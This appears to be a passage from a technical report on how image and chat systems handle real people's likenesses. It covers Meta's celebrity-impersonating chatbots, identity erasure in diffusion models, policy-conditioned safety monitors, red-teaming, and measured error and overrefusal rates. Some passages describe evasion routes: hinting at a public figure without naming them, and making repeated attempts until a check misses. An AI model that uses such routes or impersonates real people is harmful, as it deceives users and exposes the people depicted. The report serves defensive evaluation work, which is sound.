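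Meta prohibited "direct impersonation", but its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable if they were labelled as parody. Some of the bots had no label, and on the others the label contradicted the bot's messages to users. A bot that claims to be Taylor Swift and flirts with users does not obviously parody anything. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted that the bots would qualify for California's exception for entirely new works, because they simply used the stars' images.

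A label may also fail with the people who need it most. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. The bot was a variant of a persona Meta created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, so her cooperation hadn't prevented the confusion. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, warned that performers are at risk too, because stalkers may become attached to a bot that claims to be the star.

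Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared, and had removed the employee's bots earlier in August, after Reuters began testing them. By then, users had interacted with the employee's bots more than 10 million times. Stone blamed the intimate images on poor enforcement of existing rules and declined to comment on the deletions. He described only one rule change, a revision of internal guidelines that had allowed romantic conversations with children, and announced no change to the parody exception. OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the case as harm that had already happened.

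### Measuring the difference a real name makes

The Reuters tests show what Meta's bots would do with celebrities but include no comparison with invented characters. It is unclear whether anyone in 2025 or 2026 has measured how often language models write harmful text about named real people compared with invented ones in otherwise identical requests. XSTest comes closest among the tests described earlier, but its questions ask for personal facts, not stories.

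A paired test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could send a model 300 requests for unflattering stories twice each, once about a public figure who has agreed to take part and once about an invented person with the same job. Suppose the model writes both stories for 60 requests, neither for 180, only the one about the invented person for 45 and only the one about the real person for 15 (again, invented numbers). It would have complied with 25% of the requests about real people and 35% of those about invented people. Only the 60 requests where it wrote just one story help measure the effect of the name. If the name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur less than one time in 1,000.

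The same design would fail for private individuals because a model can't distinguish an unknown real name from an invented one, so swapping them should change nothing. The researchers would have to vary the evidence instead, for example by including a real local incident in one version and a made-up one in the other. They would also have to spread the clues over several messages in some trials, because a model that takes the Marlsby leak into account in a single long prompt might fail to do so by the sixth message.

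### The case for latitude

Much valuable writing is about real people who would prefer it didn't exist. Satire usually needs a specific target. Biographers have to describe affairs, debts and crimes. Voters write speeches against candidates, and OpenAI's rules allow a persuasive speech for or against one. Fans have long written stories about the members of their favourite bands, most of which are clearly fiction.

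American law allows a lot of this kind of speech. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody advertisement in which a famous preacher describes having sex with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. A chatbot company can set stricter rules, but if the few companies that run the leading models all refused to mock the powerful, they would affect far more writing than one timid publisher would.

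The usual reply is that these arguments apply to people who can answer back publicly, as a senator can by holding a press conference. The night manager of a warehouse has no such platform, and posting a correction in the staff group chat would probably spread the story further. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), when it let states give private individuals more protection against libel than public figures. It reasoned that private individuals have less access to the media to rebut a falsehood and haven't sought public attention.

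This is a good reason to be more careful with private individuals, but it doesn't justify keeping them out of stories. Nearly every memoir includes parents, former partners and bosses who never agreed to appear. Someone writing about an abusive father needs to use the real events, and has as much right to describe them as if the father were well known. The warehouse worker has no platform either, and may be writing about Dana because complaining to her superiors changed nothing.

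The two positions conflict less over Dana's story than they seem to. The worker can mock her for taking credit and for leaving everyone in the car park without inventing anything serious about her. An invented theft is different, because her colleagues might believe it and she would have to prove she didn't take the money. If the theft did happen, the story may be the worker's way of reporting it, and the model can't determine from the seven messages whether it happened.

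## Training and red-teaming

Developers can influence how a system treats real people before any user sends a request. Training can act at four points:

| What the developer changes | Aim | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and captions | The image model never connects a name with a face | Public figures |
| The finished image model | It loses a face it has learned | Public figures who object |
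| The chat model | It refuses a request or makes it safe | Anyone the conversation reveals |
| The safety monitor | It applies a written policy to requests and pictures | Anyone the policy covers |

### Filtering images and captions

An image model can draw Senator Marsh from her name if its training data paired the name with her face. A developer can remove that pairing by deleting either the pictures of her or her name from the captions. If the developer deletes only the name, the model can still learn from the pictures what a podium looks like. But her face also stays in the data, and the model may associate it with some other word, as happened with the people in the T-shirt photos.

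Captions can also lose names by accident. OpenAI generated highly descriptive captions for Sora's training data so that the model would follow instructions more closely. Such a caption might describe "a woman in a red coat at a podium" where the original caption named the senator. OpenAI doesn't say whether its captions kept names. The filters it describes for DALL·E 3 and Sora removed explicit, violent and hateful material, not particular people.

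Filtering training data can skew what a model learns. Women appeared in a disproportionate share of the images that OpenAI's sexual-content filter removed, which biased the model against drawing women. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened its broad filters and relied more on narrow ones for the worst material. A filter for celebrities could create similar biases, for example against drawing older women if most of those in the data were politicians and actresses.

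Filtering also doesn't help someone who objects after the model is finished. The developer would then have to retrain the model or erase that person's face from it.

### How erasure works

Most research on erasure concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. At every step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. If ε(c) is the prediction with prompt c and ε(∅) is the prediction without a prompt, the difference

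δ = ε(c) − ε(∅)

is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture.

*Set You Straight* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two training objectives. The first trains the model to predict ε(∅) − ηδ whenever the prompt contains the person's name, where η sets the strength. The name then pushes the picture away from the face it used to produce. The second trains the model to respond to the name as it would to a harmless "anchor" that the developer picks. *UnHype* (2026) uses "a man" as the anchor for Adam Driver and "a woman" for Amy Adams.

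Steering image generation away from a face can spoil the whole picture, because the early steps determine its layout. Li and colleagues therefore steer only in the later steps. Anchors avoid this problem, but a badly chosen anchor can make complex scenes look unnatural.

Both objectives need a second part that penalises changes to everything else. When Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from a model without holding its no-prompt prediction steady, the model also got worse at drawing other celebrities.

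Erasing a person from a model can take little compute. *GEM* (2026), which works on a newer relative of diffusion models, took about a minute on one graphics card to erase Albert Einstein or Angela Merkel.

### Scoring an erasure

Researchers usually generate pictures of erased and retained celebrities and run a celebrity detector on both. *SELECT* (2025) does this for 200 celebrities and combines the results in one score:

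H = 2 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/K)

where E is the share of pictures of erased celebrities that the detector still recognises, and K is the share for retained celebrities. If the detector recognises 10% of the erased and 80% of the retained, H is about 85%. A method that ruined every face would have an E of zero, but its K would be near zero too, and so would its H.

*SELECT* tests whether giving each celebrity a separate anchor works better than using "a person" for everyone. Separate anchors raised H from 82.0% to 88.0% with one erasure method. With another, they made erasure more thorough but preserved slightly fewer of the other celebrities, and H fell from 87.3% to 86.3%.

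A low E can be misleading, because a detector can't recognise anyone in a picture without a face. *TEA* (2026) reports how often several methods still drew a face when asked for an erased celebrity. The rate was above 98% for GLoCE and UCE, but only 66% to 74% for ESD, an older method. If a detector recognised the celebrity in 10% of all pictures but only 70% contained a face, the recognition rate among pictures with faces would be about 14%. *Z-Erase* (2026) adds that detectors can miss faint likenesses and can't tell a clean erasure from a damaged picture.

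### Damage to similar people

*T2VUnlearning* (2025) notes that faces are harder to erase cleanly than objects because they resemble one another more. *EraseSAE* (2026) reports an example from video models. After the rival method VideoEraser had erased Donald Trump, the detector recognised him in only 3% of videos, but it recognised the other four celebrities in the test only 52.1% of the time. By the formula above, H would be about 68%. Erasure may not have caused all the misses on the other four, since detectors also fail on faces from unedited models.

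*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures how much erasing one celebrity from a model changes its pictures of others, using FID, a statistic that is lower when two sets of images are more alike. When an earlier method erased Bruce Lee, the FID was 13.1 for Tom Cruise and 5.1 to 6.7 for Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway. The new method reduced Cruise's figure to 5.9 and lowered the other three as well. Cruise was the only other man, which fits the idea that erasure most affects pictures of people similar to the one erased, but four people are too few to establish it. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) reports the same tendency for concepts in general.

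A crude edit to how a model processes one name, such as "John Lennon," may also damage how it processes another that shares a word, such as "John Wayne."

*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) limits this damage by adjusting the edit to each word in the prompt. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find a direction that separates prompts about the target from prompts about everyone else, measures how far each word lies along it, and subtracts at most that amount. In an invented example, "Obama" scores 4 and "Biden" scores 0.5. Subtracting 4 from every word's score would erase Obama but push Biden to −3.5, far outside the normal range. The method instead reduces both scores to zero, which changes Biden much less.

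Shivam and colleagues tested this on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities, eight of whom were targets, and found that it balanced erasing the target with sparing similar people better than six other methods did. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, so the balance may differ on current models.

Even a perfect erasure removes the senator from satire that the policy allows as well as from pictures that it forbids, because it acts on identity regardless of content. It also does nothing for the neighbour, whose face comes from the reference photo. *IREU* (2026) tries to fill that gap by retraining the part of a portrait generator that reads reference photos, so that it misreads certain people's faces. But the developer needs photos of those people, which raises the same consent problems as a face gallery.

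Erasure is also weaker for models that people can download. Shivam and colleagues note that their method offers no protection against someone who controls the code. Mai and colleagues warn that combining a model with other tools can restore what a developer thought they had erased.

### Teaching the chat model to refuse or rewrite

In ChatGPT, the chat model passes the user's requests to the image generator, so a developer can train it to refuse a request or to pass on a safer one. Changing only its written instructions takes less work. OpenAI compared the two approaches when it wanted DALL·E 3's prompts to describe people more diversely. On a test of whether rewritten prompts met its guidelines, the original instructions scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by a small model trained for the task raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the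 improved instructions, partly because a second rewrite would have slowed the service.

The same rewriting step also removed names, so extra training might help with that too, although the test didn't measure it. Training examples should include harmless requests that closely resemble forbidden ones, such as a request to depict a village baker who shares a senator's name. Otherwise the model may learn to react to the name alone, as GPT-4 probably did when it refused questions about James Bond.

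When DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual imagery flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again instead of refusing, using the classifier's signal to steer the new picture away from sexual content. A likeness classifier could in principle steer a picture away from a real person's face in the same way.

### PolicyShiftGuard and changing policies

A monitor trained on one fixed set of rules may be useless to a service with different ones. For example, a stock-photo site might forbid celebrity faces, while an art tool that permits parody might allow them. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small monitors to judge each image by the policy supplied with it.

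A celebrity face is defined as the clearly identifiable face of a real public figure, such as an actor, influencer, politician or athlete. It must be "recognizable enough to be attributed to a specific person", but it can appear in a photograph, an AI-generated likeness or a realistic illustration. A private person's face, such as a neighbour's, doesn't qualify. A separate entry records whether an image shows any clear face.

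Three vision-language models answered factual questions about each image. A program then labelled the image by applying the policy's rule, such as "block if there is a celebrity face or a brand logo", to the majority answers. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, but that doesn't guarantee accuracy, because they might all fail to recognise the same minor politician.

Training had two stages. In the first, the monitor saw 3,000 examples, each with an image and seven policies on subjects such as nudity, violence and privacy. Song and colleagues shuffled the order and numbering of the policies so that the monitor had to read them. The second stage used 1,908 pairs, in which the same image came once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. Part of the training objective was

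L = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ is the monitor's score for "block" under the stricter policy, s₂ is its score under the looser one, and m is the required gap. If m is 2 and the scores are 3 and 2.5, the gap is only 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5. Once the gap reaches 2, the penalty disappears. The monitor can't satisfy this by learning that certain images are bad, because the image is identical both times. Without this part, the larger monitor's average F1 score on the whole benchmark fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

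Song and colleagues did not report results for celebrity faces alone. These are the accuracies for the category that also includes fictional characters, logos and counterfeit goods:

| Model | Policy seen in training (37 items) | New policies (169 items) |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 94.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which they trained the 7B monitor | 94.6% | 45.0% |
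| GPT-5.4 | 91.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 56.2% |

The second column is good evidence that the larger monitor learned to apply unfamiliar rules about brands and characters. Both new policies permit celebrity faces, so neither column shows whether the monitor blocks a celebrity's face when a policy forbids it. The correct answer on all 37 items seems to have been "allow", since a model that hardly ever blocks anything scored 100% and one that blocks almost everything scored 0%.

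The privacy results are more informative about faces. One familiar privacy policy allows clear faces and another forbids them. On the 139 items for familiar privacy policies, which also covered things like licence plates, the larger monitor was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% for GPT-5.4. But its accuracy was only 15.3% on a new policy that rejects everything except identity documents and bank cards, so it can fail badly when a rule is unlike those in its training.

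Song and colleagues also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning before answering. These were slower and less accurate, and the larger one had an average F1 of 64.6%. OpenAI, by contrast, trained Sora 2's output monitor specifically to reason about content policies. Both choices may be sensible, because reasoning may help a larger model more, and a slower check matters less when the video itself takes a long time to generate.

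### Why a prompt is a poor label for its picture

Training a classifier to check finished pictures takes thousands of labelled examples. The easiest way to get them is to give each picture the label of its prompt. OpenAI started this way when it built DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual imagery, using a text filter to sort the prompts into safe and unsafe. But unsafe prompts produced harmless pictures often enough that the wrong labels made the classifier worse.

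OpenAI ran the pictures through a Microsoft service that scores how sexual an image looks, because checking every picture by hand would have taken too long. The service's yes-or-no labels were unreliable, so staff checked 1,024 pictures across the range of scores, chose a better cut-off and used it to relabel the rest.

Pictures with only a small offensive area were still a problem. OpenAI made training examples by pasting a sexual image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also pasted harmless patches into other copies, so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to spot pasting. Finally, the classifier examined three overlapping parts of each picture instead of only the centre. These are the results at each stage on 64 difficult sexual images, many with small offensive areas, and the false-positive rate on a separate test:

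| Stage | Hard images caught, of 64 | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts, better training settings | 7 | 16.9% |
| Relabelled with the Microsoft scores | 24 | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 | 10.6% |
| Pasted examples added | 41 | 10.4% |
| Three parts of each picture examined | 50 | 10.4% |

Relabelling more than tripled the catches while cutting false positives by over 40%. A looser threshold would normally have raised both.

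Prompts are probably even worse labels for likeness. In the Sony AI test, most of the Daniel Craig prompts that got past the filters produced nobody recognisable. If a developer labelled all of those pictures "Daniel Craig", a classifier trained on them would learn to identify strangers as Craig. A request for a plain T-shirt can also produce a picture of a real person, whom a label based on the prompt would miss. Likeness labels have to come from comparing the generated face with a photo of the person, preferably with a human check.

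### Red-teaming, step by step

Red-teaming can reveal failures that a developer didn't think to cover in the training data. For depictions of real people, it makes sense to start with a list of cases to test, such as a public figure identified by name, a public figure identified only by description, a private individual in an uploaded photo, and a character who shares a real person's name. Testing only famous names reveals little about the other cases.

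Testers of DALL·E 3 found that they could produce known public figures without naming them, by using keywords that suggested who the person was. OpenAI then built a repeatable test. GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures, and OpenAI took another 500 from early users' requests that had seemed likely to produce one. A classifier detected faces in the resulting images, GPT-4 tried to identify them, and people reviewed the identifications. The users' prompts were less explicit, so they were a better test of accidental likenesses.

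Testers recruited by OpenAI in nine countries examined more than 15,000 Sora generations between September and December 2024. They uploaded images and videos, including some of public figures and some made by AI, and tried the editing tools. They found gaps in the checks on uploads and outputs, and some failures appeared only after several rounds of editing. OpenAI used the results to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds.

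To test Sora 2's safeguards separately from the video model, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red-teamers and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse. It graded the resulting videos and used them as an automatic test of the checks that real users would face. An ordinary model would have refused to make most of the worst videos, so OpenAI couldn't have tested whether the output check would catch them. OpenAI can also rerun the test whenever it changes a filter.

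When developers retune a threshold on a red-team test, they have to allow for ordinary traffic having a much larger share of harmless requests than the test does. They should also keep some attacks out of the tuning, or they will only learn how well the system handles attacks it was adjusted to stop.

Red-teamers mostly look for requests that a model should have refused but didn't, so other testers have to find the acceptable requests it refuses. More than 300 artists made over 500,000 requests during Sora's early access, and OpenAI concluded from their feedback that a storytelling tool needed more flexibility on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT did.

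### Testing with people the model doesn't know

Testing a monitor on photos of celebrities doesn't show how it would treat a photo of a private person, such as a neighbour, because it may refuse to edit a celebrity's photo when it recognises the face. But testing on the neighbour's photo without asking him would do to him what the policy is meant to prevent. Mai and colleagues note that generating a new abusive image of a victim is a further harm.

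Consenting volunteers are the best substitute for people who haven't agreed to be used in tests. They can supply ordinary photos, as the Reuters reporters did when they tested Grok, along with real local details. They can also agree beforehand on which edits the testers may try and when to delete the results. Invented people with generated faces are easier to use in large numbers, but testers can't use them to check whether a system connects a description with real events. A system that detects generated images may also treat their portraits differently from photographs.

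Neither group is a perfect proxy. Mai and colleagues warn that results from consenting adults may not apply to real victims, partly because offenders may customise models in ways that testers don't reproduce.

The law limits these tests too. In England and Wales, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime, even to test a safeguard. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides a defence for organisations that the government authorises to test AI systems, but it isn't operational yet. The defence covers intimate images of adults as well as child sexual abuse material. The United States has no comparable exemption. Children can't consent to such tests, so researchers substitute adult nudity or harmless pictures of children.

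A developer without authorisation can still test the input check with the generator switched off, so that a request the check misses produces no picture. The output check is harder to test this way because it needs pictures to examine.

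## Error rates of complete systems

A developer can test every check separately and still not know how often the whole system fails. One check may stop what another misses, and each one wrongly blocks some requests of its own. OpenAI seems to have published more results for whole systems than any other large company, from five tests:

| System | Sample | Judge | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
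| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Two sets of 500 prompts | A face detector, GPT-4 and human reviewers | Pictures of public figures |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Thousands of red-team and synthetic conversations, plus realistic prompts | An automatic grader | Forbidden pictures and wrongly refused requests |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Thousands of adversarial prompts | An automated evaluation | Videos that the output check blocks or passes |
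| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | 3,112 adversarial prompts | A model's consensus over 10 judgements | Forbidden pictures caught |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) | A fixed adversarial set | Automatic labels | Prompts that end in a forbidden picture |

Only the 2023 DALL·E 3 test counted images in which a real person appeared. The later tests counted violations of any rule, and by then OpenAI's rules for still images allowed many pictures of adult public figures. A harmless picture of Senator Marsh would therefore have been an error in the 2023 test but a correct result in the March 2025 test.

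### Public figures in DALL·E 3

In a test with 500 prompts written by GPT-4, OpenAI found public figures in 2.5% of the early version's images and in none of the launch version's. The early rate was already low, probably because ChatGPT was replacing many of the names before they reached the image model. If the launch version made one image per prompt, finding none in 500 images means its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

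OpenAI's second set came from an early trial with more than 100,000 requests. Only about 3,500 images (under 2.6%) had shown public figures, so a random 500 would have included about 13 of them. The launch version handled the 500 harder prompts like this:

| Outcome | Share | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 145 |
| Picture without a public figure | About 36.5% | About 182 |
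| Picture of a public figure | About 0.7% | 3 or 4 |

The system refused 62.8% of the prompts. Of the pictures it did deliver, about 2% showed a public figure.

It is hard to say how many of the 314 refusals were mistakes, because the early model sometimes drew a real celebrity when the user had asked only for "a famous pop-star", and some of those users would have been happy with an invented singer. OpenAI didn't report how many of the refused prompts were aimed at a real person, so the test gives a false-negative rate but no false-positive rate.

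### What the chat model's refusals cost

For the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI reported both kinds of error as two scores:

- *not_unsafe* measures how often the system avoids producing something that breaks the policy.
- *not_overrefuse* measures how often the system avoids refusing a request that the policy allows.

A perfect system would score 1 on both. OpenAI calculated the scores first with only the checks on prompts and finished images, then with the chat model's own refusals added:

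| Test prompts | Not_unsafe, checks only | Not_unsafe, with refusals | Not_overrefuse, checks only | Not_overrefuse, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red-teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red-team prompts, the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. For 1,000 forbidden requests and 1,000 allowed ones, that would mean 16 fewer forbidden pictures and 85 more wrong refusals. This might be worthwhile if the 16 pictures were intimate images of private individuals, but not if they were slightly too gory.

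The refusals reduced unsafe output but increased overrefusal, by amounts that depended on the subject. In 364 human-written tests on erotic content, they raised not_unsafe from 0.971 to 0.979 and lowered not_overrefuse from 0.912 to 0.884. In 1,266 tests on violent, abusive or hateful pictures, not_unsafe rose from 0.914 to 0.952, while not_overrefuse fell from 0.917 to 0.795. OpenAI says it has stronger safeguards against sexual deepfakes, but its results for erotic content don't separate real people from invented ones.

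On realistic prompts, the refusals made almost no difference to either score. The system wrongly refused only 0.7% of allowed requests, a twentieth of the red-team rate. But surprisingly, it did worse at avoiding forbidden pictures than it had on the red-team prompts. The realistic set contained only text prompts and may have had a different mix of violations, which might explain the gap. OpenAI gave no sample size, so part of the gap could also be chance.

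The denominator for the 0.932 figure is also unclear. The figure probably covers only the forbidden requests among the realistic prompts. If it covered all the realistic prompts, nearly 7% of them would have produced a forbidden picture, which seems too high for ordinary use.

These scores may not be simple counts either. In one set of 25 tests on instructions for illegal activities, not_unsafe was 0.999, but one failure in 25 would give 0.96 and no failures would give 1. OpenAI doesn't explain the figure, though it may have averaged many runs of each test.

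### When violations are rare

The Sora 2 results on sexual content, described earlier, are the most relevant to likeness, though they cover only the output check. Among videos that used someone's likeness, the check blocked 98.4% of unsafe ones and passed 97.6% of acceptable ones.

OpenAI doesn't define "use of likeness", but given the opt-in rule at launch, the category probably covered mainly people who had recorded their own likeness. If so, the system already had the information that a real person was involved, and the results measure how well it judged the content, not whether it would have recognised a stranger.

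Even with these good results, most blocks would be wrong if violations were rare. Suppose 10,000 videos with a likeness reach the check, and 100 of them break the rules. The check blocks about 98 of those 100, but it also blocks 2.4% of the 9,900 acceptable videos, or about 238. About 29% of the 336 blocks are therefore correct.

In general, if p is the share of videos that break the rules, r is the share of those that the check blocks, and s is the share of acceptable videos that it passes, then

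precision = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p)).

With r at 98.4% and s at 97.6%, precision falls quickly as violations become rarer:

| Videos that break the rules | Correct blocks per 10,000 videos | Wrong blocks per 10,000 videos | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,920 | 120 | 98% |
| 10% | 984 | 216 | 82% |
| 1% | 98 | 238 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 240 | 4% |

If 1% of videos break the rules, the check would have to pass about 99% of acceptable videos for half of its blocks to be correct, and about 99.9% for 90% of its blocks to be correct.

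If an input check removed nine-tenths of the violations before generation, violations would fall from 1% to about 0.1% of the videos reaching the output check, and only about 4% of that check's blocks would be correct. The output check would be as accurate as before and would still stop nearly every forbidden video that reached it. Low precision at the output check can therefore mean that the earlier checks are working.

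### Why ordinary traffic is different

The 29% is probably too pessimistic. It is calculated as if the acceptable videos in ordinary use were as easy to mistake for forbidden ones as those in the test, but red-teamers look for difficult cases. They might ask for a scene at a nude beach or a medical drawing, while most users want something like a birthday card with a friend on it.

The GPT-4o results give a rough idea of the difference, because the same system faced both kinds of prompt. This table applies them to traffic in which 1% of requests are forbidden, treating not_unsafe as the share of forbidden requests that the system stops:

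| Scores taken from | Correct blocks, checks only | Correct blocks, with the chat model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 14% | 6% |
| Realistic prompts | 70% | 57% |

Whether most blocks are right or wrong therefore depends on which test is used. Even the realistic set may understate the system's precision, because OpenAI chose the prompts from its various safety categories, and many real requests fall outside all of them.

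Forbidden requests in ordinary use also differ from those in the test. Someone who wants a degrading picture of a colleague can try again after every refusal. If the check misses 1.6% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who makes 40 attempts has about a 48% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent. Repeating nearly the same request may fail every time, while a user who learns from each refusal may do better than this calculation predicts. The error rate per request can therefore be low even if many determined users eventually succeed.

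### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in two modes: the standard one, and a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws. The prompts covered every safety category, so the results aren't specific to likeness. A grading model first decided which finished pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of those pictures the prompt check, the image check or both would have caught:

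| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode produced forbidden pictures 6.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, because it was trained to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures. Its recall was much lower, but the forbidden pictures that went undetected made up almost the same share of all pictures generated in the two modes, at 0.9% and 0.8%. The violations that remained in thinking mode may also have been harder to catch because they were subtler than the ones it avoided.

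A second check helps most when it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the two checks had erred independently, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 pictures in standard mode and about 56 of the 464 in thinking mode. They actually both missed 27 and 58. Their mistakes therefore overlapped only a little more than independent mistakes would have, at least for violations in general. The overlap could be much greater for pictures of someone neither check recognises.

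The thinking-mode sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests. OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again because the first run produced very few forbidden pictures, so several of the 58 misses may come from one difficult prompt.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts. A forbidden picture got through for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of the differences in this rate was statistically significant, overall or within any category.

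Images 2.0 had missed only 0.9% in standard mode in April. The prompts, labels and safeguards may all have changed by September, so the difference doesn't show that the model got worse. Similarly, a lower figure in a newer system card is evidence of progress only if both models were given the same test.

Some of these percentages may represent only a few failures. For sexual pictures, the rates were 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0, which is consistent with one, two and four failures on 193 prompts. In the mixed "other" category, which includes compromising depictions of real people, the rates were 1.64%, 1.53% and 2.08%, which is consistent with 15, 14 and 19 failures on about 900 prompts. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those failures involved a real person.

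### Google, Meta and xAI

Google reports picture quality in detail but says much less about safety errors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for the model also known as Nano Banana Pro, ranks it against four rivals on tasks such as editing doodles and charts, with a margin of error for each score. For safety, it describes red-teaming and other evaluations without giving error rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) also describe safety evaluations without giving error rates.

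Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a video model, also omits safety error rates. It does report that the model can change what people say in an existing video, and that Google restricted this ability at launch while it studied how to offer it safely. Google has since published cards for newer image and video models.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro. All nine prompts that involved public figures, including Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, produced pictures of them. Because there were only nine, the true rate for similar requests could be as low as two-thirds. Google had no stated policy against such pictures, so these were not failures to recognise anyone. In August 2024, NewsGuard had found that Midjourney blocked every request for pictures of Trump or Joe Biden. The two results reflect different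 policies and don't show which company is better at identifying people.

Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Image in July with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this and were not notified when someone made a picture of them. Because the tag identifies the person, even one who is not a public figure, the errors to measure are in consent and content rather than identification. Meta says the tool has built-in protections, but it is unclear whether the company has published how often they fail.

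xAI doesn't seem to have published a system card for Grok's image generation. The best figures come from the Reuters test, in which Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests across two batches. Reuters tested only requests that a careful system should refuse, so its results give no rate of wrong refusals.

### Errors that the published tests don't separate

A single score can hide a serious weakness in handling one kind of evidence. Suppose a test contains 900 forbidden requests that name the person and 100 that only describe them. A system that stops 99% of the first group and 60% of the second would score about 95% overall. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o generator on synthetic conversations with and without uploaded images but combined the results, so they don't show whether the system protected a named senator better than a neighbour in a photo. OpenAI's separate test of the photorealistic-person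 classifier covers only one step in handling uploads.

The largest gap in these tests is private individuals. The DALL·E 3 test relied mainly on GPT-4 to identify faces, which works only for people GPT-4 can recognize. A picture resembling the pharmacist would have been correctly counted as showing no public figure, so the test doesn't measure how well the system protects people like her. The later tests may have included harassment of private people, but their results don't include a count of such cases. OpenAI acknowledges that users may bully someone in ways "that would only be apparent to the intended recipient". An automatic grader would probably miss those pictures too, so they wouldn't be counted among the system's errors.

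None of the five tests reports results for misspelled names. A system could pass every prompt that spells a name correctly and still fail on ordinary typing errors. A useful test would include each name in three forms: spelled correctly, misspelled, and replaced by a similar name belonging to someone else. The third form would show whether the system caught misspellings only by also blocking requests for unrelated people. The Sony AI benchmark compared named and unnamed subjects across fourteen models but also omitted misspellings.

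OpenAI published demographic results for the people the GPT-4o generator drew when a prompt said something like "a doctor". Of the individuals it drew, 79% were male and 67% were White. There is no similar breakdown of whose pictures the safeguards wrongly blocked or whom they failed to protect. Face recognition error rates vary widely between groups, so an average error rate for the safeguards could hide a large difference.

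Nearly all of these results depend on an automatic grader, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often its graders agree with people about real people's likenesses. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements, which reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the grader makes every time, such as failing to recognize that a face belongs to a real person. If the grader and both checks had all missed another 50 forbidden pictures for that reason, the system would have caught 658 of 735 in standard mode, or 89.5%, but its published recall would still have been 96.1%.

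Raw agreement with human reviewers can also be misleading when violations are rare. If a grader and a reviewer each flag 10% of pictures and agree on 90% of all pictures, they seem to agree well. But two judges who each flagged a random 10% would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

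Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader and the reviewer would each have flagged only half of the pictures that the other flagged.

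## Choosing a response when identity is uncertain

A grader and a human reviewer may disagree about a picture because the evidence is ambiguous, but the service still has to respond to the user. To respond consistently, it needs an estimate of how likely the request is to target a real person and a rule for what to do at each probability.

### Adding up weak clues

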